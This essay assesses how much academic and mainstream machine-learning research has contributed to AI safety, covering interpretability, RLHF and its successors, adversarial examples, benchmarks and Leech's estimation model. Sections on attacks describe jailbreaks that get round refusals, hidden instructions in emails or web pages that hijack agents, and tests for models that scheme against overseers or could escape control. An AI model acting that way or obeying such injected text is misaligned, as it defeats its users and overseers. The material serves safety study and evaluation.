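Saphra and Wiegreffe give an explanation that relies less on carelessness. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where saliency was the dominant approach and circuits were new. In 2021 the circuits researchers turned to language models, where academics had been pursuing similar goals for about five years with probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons. The newcomers mostly came from outside language processing. Until mid-2023 they shared their findings on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication altogether, for fear of speeding up capabilities. Many academics did not know the newcomers' community existed.

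A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed activation patching, the replacement of one internal activation with another, to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Similarly, Anthropic's publicity piece *Unlocking AI understanding* says that its team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning, a sparse coding method, to study AI models. Anthropic can fairly claim to have pioneered its use on a large production model, but Yun and colleagues had applied it to transformers two years before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*.

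Academics were suspicious of the safety community too. Until recently most of them dismissed alignment as fringe, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and Saphra compares their wariness to the way people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the safety community with making interpretability popular. They also single out its discovery of induction heads, pairs of components that together continue a repeated pattern, as an advance on earlier studies of individual components.

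Safety researchers can answer that most of the academic literature was not worth reading for their purposes. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* who had surveyed explainability methods estimated that more than 90% of the work does very little to show how models work mechanistically, citing Adebayo's results as evidence. The commenter argued that most of it aims to increase users' trust, often without checking whether that trust is warranted. Leech, whose post argued for counting academic work, agreed that trust was being confused with trustworthiness and admitted to mostly ignoring explainability research. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make the related philosophical argument that explainable AI takes systems apart piece by piece and does not provide the understanding of how they work as a whole that safety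 requires.

The 90% figure is one person's impression, but the point is plausible for heat maps and other explanations meant for users. It does not rebut Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose examples are studies of models' internals that safety researchers later repeated. Mechanistic methods can also have the faults that Adebayo found in saliency methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistics appeared to detect a response to human emotions.

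### The return to neurons

Some researchers have become less hopeful about fully explaining how models work. Neel Nanda, who runs mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda once hoped to reverse engineer models completely, and now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many.

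During 2026 researchers also began to question whether they needed sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its founding evidence. He and Olah had found the original example of superposition in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers it an error, because nothing later in the network reads that combination back out.

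Cammarata's preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. According to the essay, the exact shares depend on what counts as one job and how far into the weak activations one looks. Even so, the results are very different from those of 2023, when the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

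In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, which a second model used to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons active and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen model. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold across the Gemma 3 family, so researchers still have many more active neurons to interpret in larger models.

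*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons still respond to varied inputs, as earlier work observed, but the finding makes this less of an obstacle to interpreting them.

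Neurons have also begun to prove useful in audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing each neuron before and after additional training helps an auditor discover behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a method close to the probes of 2016.

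### How much of this was spillover?

Earlier work adds to the effort stock only if it made later safety research faster or better. If safety researchers worked out superposition without using the entanglement literature, the academics deserve credit for having the idea first but saved them little time. Casper's argument is therefore a reason not to count all earlier work on the same subject as safety effort, because the more the safety community reinvented, the less it had gained from the work it overlooked.

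Sparse autoencoders are a clearer case of spillover. *Towards Monosemanticity* says in its summary that it builds on earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, and its loss function is close to the one Olshausen and Field used to model vision. But 27 years passed between the two papers, and the wave of research applying sparse autoencoders to large language models began only after people worried about those models had a use for the method. People working directly on safety found the application, paid for the scaling and ran the audits. They would have had less to work with if the earlier mathematics had not existed, although it is simple enough that somebody might have worked it out anyway.

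A few general methods, and the controls that exposed their faults, helped safety researchers a great deal, while many explanations designed for users helped them little. An average relevance weight (the value to safety of a unit of mainstream work relative to a unit of direct effort) would hide that difference. So a count of explainability papers probably overstates what safety gained from them.

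Such a count can also miss benefits from other research. Cammarata retrained the old image network with architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100%, with no change in the network's size or training data. The researchers who designed those improvements had not intended to make networks easier to understand.

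## Where did the training methods, tests and models used in safety research come from?

The best-known training method to come out of safety teams is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies have used to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions. Safety researchers put it together in 2017, mostly from techniques that others had developed.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. This works well when the reward is easy to write down, like the score in a video game. Nobody knows how to write a formula for how helpful an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's judgements.

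### How preference training works

The first step is to collect comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. In some tasks, people found this easier than scoring each clip.

A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict people's choices. It gives each output a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

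P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so surprising choices change the network most. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

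Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. With language models this can go wrong, because the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that people compared, and may give high scores to very different text that nobody would like. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward becomes

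R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would give it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become twice as probable as it was originally loses β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

### Who built the parts

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, and chess ratings use much the same idea. Academics had also spent years training systems on human judgements. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced around 2009, as one of the first methods similar to modern RLHF. In TAMER, a person scores a system's actions as it acts, and the system learns to predict the scores. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted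 score, ignoring the effect on later steps, as *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) explains.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and describe their main contribution as scaling it up. Akrour's group had studied small problems, using hand-designed features of the task. Christiano's group trained deep networks to control simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and to play Atari games. They asked people to compare short clips instead of whole attempts at a task, so they collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons,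 which took a person less than an hour. A reward function that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant flip.

OpenAI and DeepMind worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the project as representative of its safety team's work, and DeepMind (2017) presented it as a first result of the two companies' collaboration on technical safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls that most machine learning researchers, and many alignment researchers, had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would take an interest in its deeper problems, such as judging actions whose consequences people cannot easily evaluate.

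The reinforcement learning algorithms came from people with more general aims. Christiano's team used two existing ones, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. A month later Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which became the usual choice for RLHF. They worked at OpenAI too, but their stated goal was an algorithm that was simple, reliable and economical with data. Let q be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

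min(qA, clip(q, 1−ε, 1+ε) A),

where "clip" means that values of q outside the range count as the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, a successful action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky batch of experience cannot change the policy too much. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39.

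Ziegler and colleagues, who included Christiano, combined these parts for language in 2019. They took the drift penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. Their language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had built as part of its general research. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. The summaries were less successful. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

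Any one of the borrowed parts could probably have been replaced. RLHF had already worked without PPO, and Christiano and colleagues noted that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm would do. Capable language models were harder to replace. Christiano had tried RLHF on an older type of language model in mid-2017, but the results were too poor to justify scaling up.

Others might also have combined the parts into RLHF. Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summariser on human evaluations in 2019, and Christiano thinks it became increasingly certain that people would have developed RLHF anyway. If so, the safety teams contributed by making it work several years earlier, although critics argue that this also helped to speed up AI development.

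### What came after

The next important step came from a university. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, starts from a known result. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, the policy that earns the most reward after the drift penalty is

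π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences. The formula then predicts people's choices from the language model's own probabilities, so ordinary training can fit the model to those choices directly. Before training, the predicted chance that people prefer either answer in a pair is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance of the preferred answer being chosen, with β = 1, rises to 4/(4+1), or 80%.

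DPO performed about as well as PPO-based methods or better, with almost no tuning. This made preference training practical for groups without a large engineering team, including academic safety researchers. Safety research had also contributed to DPO, because the Stanford group was simplifying a method that safety teams had popularised.

More recently, the main advances in training have come from work on mathematics and code. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train models to reason. A program checks whether each answer is right, so people don't have to compare outputs. A popular algorithm for this is GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's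 standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Because GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline, it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward.

A program cannot check whether advice is honest or a refusal is reasonable the way it can check a sum. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), learned preference models apply to almost any task but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Many researchers now use rubrics for tasks without such outcomes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before a formula combines the judgments into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided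 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubrics as most attractive where correctness cannot be decided externally, and gives safety as one example. The survey also notes that GRPO is a popular way to train on rubrics, so an algorithm from research on mathematical reasoning now helps train models on safety criteria.

### Adversarial examples

The tests that safety researchers use have a longer history outside the field. Battista Biggio, a computer security researcher at the University of Cagliari, dates the first academic work on attacking machine learning systems to 2004–2006 (Biggio, 2025, in *Wild Patterns*). An early target was the spam filter, which spammers could fool by rewording their messages.

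Deep learning researchers took up the subject after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported two surprises about image classifiers. One concerned the meaning of individual neurons. The other was that a tiny change to an image, almost invisible to a person, could make a network misclassify it. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that

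f(x + r) = l,

where f is the classifier. With such changes they got one leading network to label a whole set of photographs as ostriches. They named the altered images adversarial examples and found that many also fooled other networks. Among six small networks for reading handwritten digits, images made to fool one network caused error rates of between 2% and 87% in another. The authors came from Google, Facebook and two universities, and wanted to understand what neural networks learn.

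Thousands of papers on attacks and defences followed. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of them until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is almost six times the 2,328 safety papers counted at the three leading machine learning conferences. Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's selection and had added 2,806 papers by September 2026. The newer entries include papers on malware detection, road signs, and attacks on language models and robots.

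In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini said that ten years and more than nine thousand papers had brought "very limited progress" on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best defences improved steadily up to 2020 and then levelled off. Some published defences were also much weaker than their authors believed. Carlini's example was a recent defence from a leading security conference. Changing a single character in the attack code used to test it cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 5%.

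Defences against adversarial examples are unusually easy to test. Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use the same mathematics to adjust an image so that the errors increase. In slides from an earlier talk, Carlini (2022) compared the field with symmetric-key cryptography, where researchers had settled on an excellent cipher within about six years. Work on adversarial examples had gone on for longer than that, and undergraduates were still breaking the defences, although Carlini thought there had been some progress.

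Lack of effort is therefore a poor explanation for the slow progress. The safety organisation FAR AI reached a similar conclusion in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which used two criteria for comparing causes and rated adversarial robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability (solvability). If returns are logarithmic, the latest 2,806 papers are only about a quarter of a doubling, so even a large year's output should bring little progress.

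The choice of problem may be part of the trouble. Most of the papers let an attacker see the whole network but change each pixel only slightly. This problem is narrow, and Carlini suggested that it may also have been too hard. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) asked researchers to look beyond small changes and to study attackers with more realistic access. Carlini co-wrote it with John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, and others, so the people who built mainstream tools sometimes also helped set the agenda for safety.

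The failures still helped safety researchers avoid relying on methods that don't work, though fewer than thirteen thousand papers would probably have been enough to teach them this. FAR AI concluded that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, and became most interested in alignment methods that would still work if the AI systems helping to supervise a model could be exploited. Carlini similarly advised the alignment researchers to choose problems that they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

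### Attacks on language models

Language models made research on adversarial examples much more relevant to safety. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets round the refusal. Some jailbreaks use ordinary persuasion or role-play. Others come from automated searches for text that makes the model more likely to comply. These searches apply to text the approach used in 2013 to find pixel changes that make an image classifier give the wrong answer.

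The approach works less well on text. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first released in 2025, Javier Rando, Carlini and two colleagues argue that research on attacks has become harder in almost every respect. An image attack has a clear goal (the wrong label) and a clear limit (how far each pixel may change), whereas "harmful" text has no formal definition and a jailbreak can be any text. An attacker can also calculate which tiny pixel changes would strengthen an image attack, which is harder to do with text because words can't change by tiny amounts. As a result, skilled people were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods were.

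Testing a defence is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that filters answers in a similar way can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. The paper also considers the opposite view, that newer models are harder to attack and that several layers of protection may be enough in practice. It accepts that such systems protect users, but argues that fewer failures on average do not make them secure against a determined attacker.

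### Benchmarks and safety evaluations

Most tests of AI systems come from researchers who want to compare models' abilities. A typical academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions, scored by the share a model gets right. SWE-bench, from Princeton, tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Safety evaluations test for different things, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive the people supervising it.

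METR, a nonprofit that grew out of an alignment organisation Christiano founded, measures how much AI agents can do without human help. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks an agent completes. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = σ(a(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which also converts a linear probe's output into a probability. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks where t equals h. In 2025 METR reported that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bradley and Terry used the same curve, and METR checked its trend against a version of SWE-bench. METR added the human timings and the question of how soon agents might carry out long projects on their own.

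The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and tries to break their safeguards. It also publishes Inspect, free software that runs both safety tests and ordinary academic benchmarks. Apollo Research, a London organisation, checks whether models scheme against their overseers when a task gives them a reason to.

Some tests also come directly from academic security research. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and others, measures whether hidden instructions in an email or a web page can hijack an AI agent. Rando and colleagues point out that it precisely measures whether an attack worked and whether the agent still did its job, although adding new tasks takes a lot of work. The US government's AI safety institute adapted AgentDojo in January 2025 to test one of Anthropic's models.

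The balance between borrowed and new work therefore differs from that in RLHF. Mainstream researchers supplied scoring methods, practice tasks and examples of bad testing. They had little reason to ask whether a model could escape control, so safety organisations had to build most of those tests themselves.

### Models, software and computing power

Safety researchers also need models to experiment on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, so anyone can record its activations, train it further or work out an attack on it mathematically. Most of the recent studies of neurons used Qwen models from Alibaba or Gemma models from Google. Neither company trained these models mainly for safety research.

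Access to weights matters most for studies that outsiders cannot do through a company's website. Rando and colleagues complain that developers update closed models without notice, so researchers cannot tell whether an attack failed because of a better defence or a different model. Even open weights are sometimes not enough. To measure the effect of corrupted training data properly, researchers need to train one model with the bad data and one without it, and a single large training run can cost millions of dollars. When their paper first appeared, a shortage of open models that worked well as agents also held back research on hijacking, but newer open models have eased it.

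Safety researchers also relied on existing software, which is easier to overlook. The 2017 preference experiments used TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments. The simulated robots came from the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the games came from an academic collection of Atari titles. In 2020, Leandro von Werra and colleagues released TRL, a free library for training language models with reinforcement learning, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) still cites. Each tool saved safety researchers from writing thousands of lines of code before they could begin.

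These contributions are hard to express in person-years. A safety group can download a model for free that was expensive to train, but the whole cost of training it shouldn't count as safety effort. The company would have trained the model anyway, and if it had kept the weights private, researchers might have used a slightly worse model from someone else. The gain to safety is the difference between the research people did with the model and the research they could have done with the next best option. That gain may be small for a single release, but it is very large for all open models together, because most studies of models' internals outside the big companies would be impossible without them.

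AI systems now also do some of the research. Language models judge the answers in safety tests, and agents wrote the descriptions of neurons in this year's study by Tigges and colleagues. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could break published defences against adversarial examples on their own, which is much of what Carlini had spent years doing by hand. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in their original, messy code, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. On simplified versions designed like security exercises, Opus 4 scored 79% and Sonnet 3.5 scored 75%. Both models are now well behind the best available. Companies built these models as general products, but the models do work that would otherwise take researchers' time, and a count of FTEs omits that work.

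| Tool | Who built it | Original purpose | What safety-focused work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry formula | Two statisticians, 1952 | Ranking things from paired comparisons | Rewards for deep networks |
| Learning from human judgements | Academics, including Knox, Stone and Akrour | Teaching systems without a hand-written reward | Scale, then use on language models |
| PPO | Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI | General reinforcement learning | Use in RLHF |
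| Drift penalty | Jaques and colleagues | Generating music and dialogue | Use with a reward model learned from comparisons |
| DPO | Stanford academics | Simpler preference training | The earlier RLHF work that it simplified |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | Mathematical reasoning | Use with rubrics that include safety criteria |
| Adversarial examples | Security and deep learning researchers | Securing classifiers and understanding networks | Tests of refusals and safeguards |
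| Capability benchmarks | Mostly academics | Comparing models | Human timings, and tests for dangerous abilities and deception |
| Open-weight models | Mostly AI companies | General use by developers and researchers | Experiments on models' internals and weaknesses |
| Software libraries and simulators | Companies and academics | General machine learning research | Evaluation software such as Inspect |
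| AI research assistants | AI companies | General products | Use in judging answers, describing neurons and testing defences |

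## How much is a year of mainstream research worth to safety?

In a 2020 post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academic research contributes to AI safety overall. He estimated how many academics do work that bears on controlling AGI, discounted that work heavily because most of them have other aims, and compared the result with the number of people working on safety directly.

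### Leech's model

Leech starts from a rough count of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The next step is SR, the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

- C is the share of AI work that is on capabilities.
- S is the share that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
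- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first term covers capabilities research that is also safety research. Robustness is Leech's example, since a system that breaks on noisy input is both less capable and less safe. The second term covers work that was about safety from the start. Both terms include SL because the argument depends on what Leech calls the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will carry over to AGI.

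Multiplying the headcount N by SR gives the number of academics doing relevant work. Leech then applies an 80% discount, so that five of them count as one person working explicitly on AGI safety:

academic contribution = N × SR × 0.2.

The discount reflects common complaints about academia, such as paperwork, conformity and pressure to publish quickly. Leech deliberately set it very high to get a lower bound. For the same reason, the model leaves out industry and every academic field except computer science. It also excludes academia's advantages, including its many senior researchers, influence on policy and access to government funding. Perhaps a third of the safety community's own work takes place at universities, and Leech avoids double counting by treating that work as direct effort.

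The figure of 0.2 applies only to relevant work. The relevance weight of mainstream research as a whole is SR × 0.2, which is much smaller.

### A worked example

Leech put values for C, S, CS and SL into an online calculator and told readers to substitute their own. The values here are only illustrative. Let N be 90,000, C 80%, CS 5% and SL 10%. For S, take 2%, the share of AI research that the Emerging Technology Observatory classed as safety-related under its broad definition. Then

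SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.6%.

That makes 540 academics doing relevant work, who are worth 108 safety researchers after the discount. Mainstream work has a relevance weight of 0.12%, so it takes about 830 academics to match one safety researcher. Even so, the academics' total is about the same as the safety community's. One of Leech's sources for the size of that community was a review of the research published in 2019, which included about 110 researchers.

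Both terms are multiplied by SL, so SR = SL × (C × CS + S), and SR is proportional to SL.

| SL | Academics doing relevant work | Value after the discount | Relative to 110 safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 1% | 54 | 11 | a tenth |
| 10% | 540 | 108 | about equal |
| 50% | 2,700 | 540 | five times |

People who know the field well could defend any of these rows. Leech accepts that relevance would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be such different problems that work on one barely helped with the other.

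Leech concludes that the academic contribution is at least of the same order as the safety community's. Leech is highly confident that the contribution is notable but has low confidence in the particular estimates, and warns that "the output means are not to be trusted" because the variance is so large. In the table, for example, the mean contribution would be about 220 if SL were equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 50%. This is twice the middle value, because the highest case dominates the average. In a later comment, Leech thought that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

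The argument is more reliable than the individual estimates because N, the number of academics, is so large. The academics would contribute less than a tenth as much as 110 safety researchers only if their average weight were below about one in 8,000.

Newer data help with only one input, S. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the source of the earlier yearly table, puts safety's share of conference papers at about 6% in 2025, and a separate count in *Whose Safety?* (2026) also gives about 6%. Setting S to 6% raises the example's result from 108 to 180, a small change compared with the effect of SL.

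The new shares also fit the formula badly, for two reasons. First, six per cent of 90,000 academics is 5,400, about nine times the technical staff McAleese found at safety organisations, so the leading conferences are probably not typical of academic AI. Second, the yearly table uses a narrow definition of safety, so far more than 10% of the work that meets it should be relevant to long-term safety.

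The formula also counts capabilities research towards long-term safety only if it first overlaps with short-term safety. This excludes work such as sparse coding, which helped interpretability without ever being about the safety of present systems. A third term could cover such cases. If just 1% of capabilities work helped long-term safety in this way, SR would rise from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the academic contribution from 108 to 252. A best estimate should include this term, although a model built to give a lower bound can omit it.

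### Leech's list of academic contributions

If academics contribute as much as the model implies, examples should be easy to find. Leech offers a short list as a check:

- AIXI (2000), a theoretical description of an optimal reinforcement learning agent
- Gödel machines (2003), the limiting case of a program that improves itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement
- inverse reinforcement learning (2004 to 2016), which infers what an agent wants from how it behaves
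- imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations
- active learning, in which a system chooses what to ask people, and in particular TAMER (2009) and active reward learning (2014)
- empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings
- adversarial training (2015), which safety researchers used in a proposal to have AI systems debate each other
- Michael Wooldridge's work on game theory and social choice

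Leech also points to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the same topics as the safety community without mentioning AGI or alignment.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the list seemed to count against the conclusion. Shlegeris counted nine entries from two decades, yet Leech considered two works from the safety community in 2019 alone more significant than any of them. One was a proposal that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services, and the other was an analysis of how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and that someone who knew AI better could surely name many more.

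The list shows that mainstream research contributes something to safety, but a handful of remembered examples cannot show how much. In 2020 nobody would have put sparse autoencoders near the top of such a list, because safety researchers had not yet applied them to large language models. Old mainstream work can gain value when somebody finds a use for it, so any list made today will probably miss some work that turns out to matter.

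### How large should the discount be?

Shlegeris gave about 30% weight to Leech's view of the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. Shlegeris argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will not help much with some of the core problems. Shlegeris suggested working backwards from the total value of each side's work, and guessed that the safety community contributes about 70% of the total value.

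That guess implies a discount well above 80%, as Shlegeris said. If 110 safety researchers produce 70% of the value, the other 30% equals the output of about 47 safety researchers. Divided among the 540 academics in the worked example, that is 0.087 of a safety researcher each, a discount of 91%. If SL were 50%, the same value would be divided among 2,700 academics, and the discount would be 98%. Much of the disagreement about the discount could therefore come from how many academics each person has in mind.

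The same guess barely weakens Leech's main conclusion. A contribution of 30% is a little under half of one of 70%, so the two are still of the same order of magnitude. Leech agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed past contributions to alignment this way.

Leech and Shlegeris also disagreed about the value of academia's senior researchers. Leech counts them as an advantage because the safety community lacks people who can train juniors. Shlegeris doubted that most of them have useful things to say about safety, having found that academics' supervisors often had weak ideas about long-term alignment. Leech had tacitly assumed that general research skills transfer fairly well, and wondered whether this was the real point of disagreement.

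Another commenter on Leech's post thought that a single discount mixes up two kinds of help. Some research improves the wider field by supplying general tools, basic models and good practices, while other research addresses the problem itself. A well-developed field makes any nearby problem easier, but a hard problem that its researchers are not trying to solve will still need dedicated work. The commenter also expected the discount to grow, because a field branches into more directions as it expands, so a smaller share of each year's work falls near any one problem. If a field grows tenfold while the number of directions grows fivefold, the effort in each direction only doubles.

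On this view, past mainstream research could have been worth a lot to safety even if next year's is worth much less per person. An average weight based on the history of RLHF or interpretability would then overstate the value of new work. The commenter made an exception for the case where alignment becomes one of the main concerns of AI research, and the rising share of safety papers at the big conferences is some evidence that this has begun.

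The weight given to mainstream research can also depend on what safety researchers have already done. Formal methods, for example, prove that a program meets a precise specification. A sceptical commenter pointed out that nobody can write down a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", or even for recognising kittens. Better proof techniques are therefore of little use for safety until safety researchers produce such a specification, but they could become valuable soon afterwards without any change in the academic work.

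The widest range came from a commenter who signed as Vojta and asked how much is lost when researchers work on a relevant topic without knowing that AI could pose an existential risk. Vojta wrote that the loss might be only 10%, but that 98% would not be too surprising either. For the 540 academics in the example, these discounts leave the equivalent of 486 or 11 safety researchers. If SL also varies, all of academic AI is worth between about one safety researcher (SL at 1%, 98% discount) and 2,430 (SL at 50%, 10% discount).

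Vojta did not take the pessimistic case as a reason to ignore academics, because persuading them matters more when their present work contributes less to safety. If research loses 98% of its value when academics don't know the purpose, an academic who learned the purpose and chose problems accordingly would become 50 times as useful. If research loses only 10%, that academic would become about 11% more useful.

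An estimate can also penalize academic research twice for not aiming at AGI, first through a low SL and then through a high discount. Leech relied on the overlap percentages to reflect the difference between trying to solve a problem and happening to work near it, but was unsure that this was right. Using SL for the subject of the research and the discount only for how well people pursue it would avoid the double penalty.

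### Better ways to measure the weight

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the relevance weight. Leech hoped someone would replace the headcount with a measure of productivity on the real problem, and would have settled for "any proxy at all". Even the productivity of direct effort is unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast companies should develop AI, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

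The nearest thing to a weight in this recent work is an assumption. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, supposes that a company learns about safety at the rate

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α,

where s is the share of computing power given to safety research, s₀ is its usual share, and ψ is the fraction of the usual learning that needs no dedicated computing power. Gan sets both ψ and α to one half. Half of what a company normally learns then comes free, for example from studying models already in use, and doubling the computing power for safety raises total learning by about a fifth. With ψ at zero, doubling would raise it by 41%. This free learning is not the same as academic research, and Gan does not claim to have measured it. But it plays a similar part in the calculation, and the choice of one half has a large effect on how much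 dedicated work seems to achieve.

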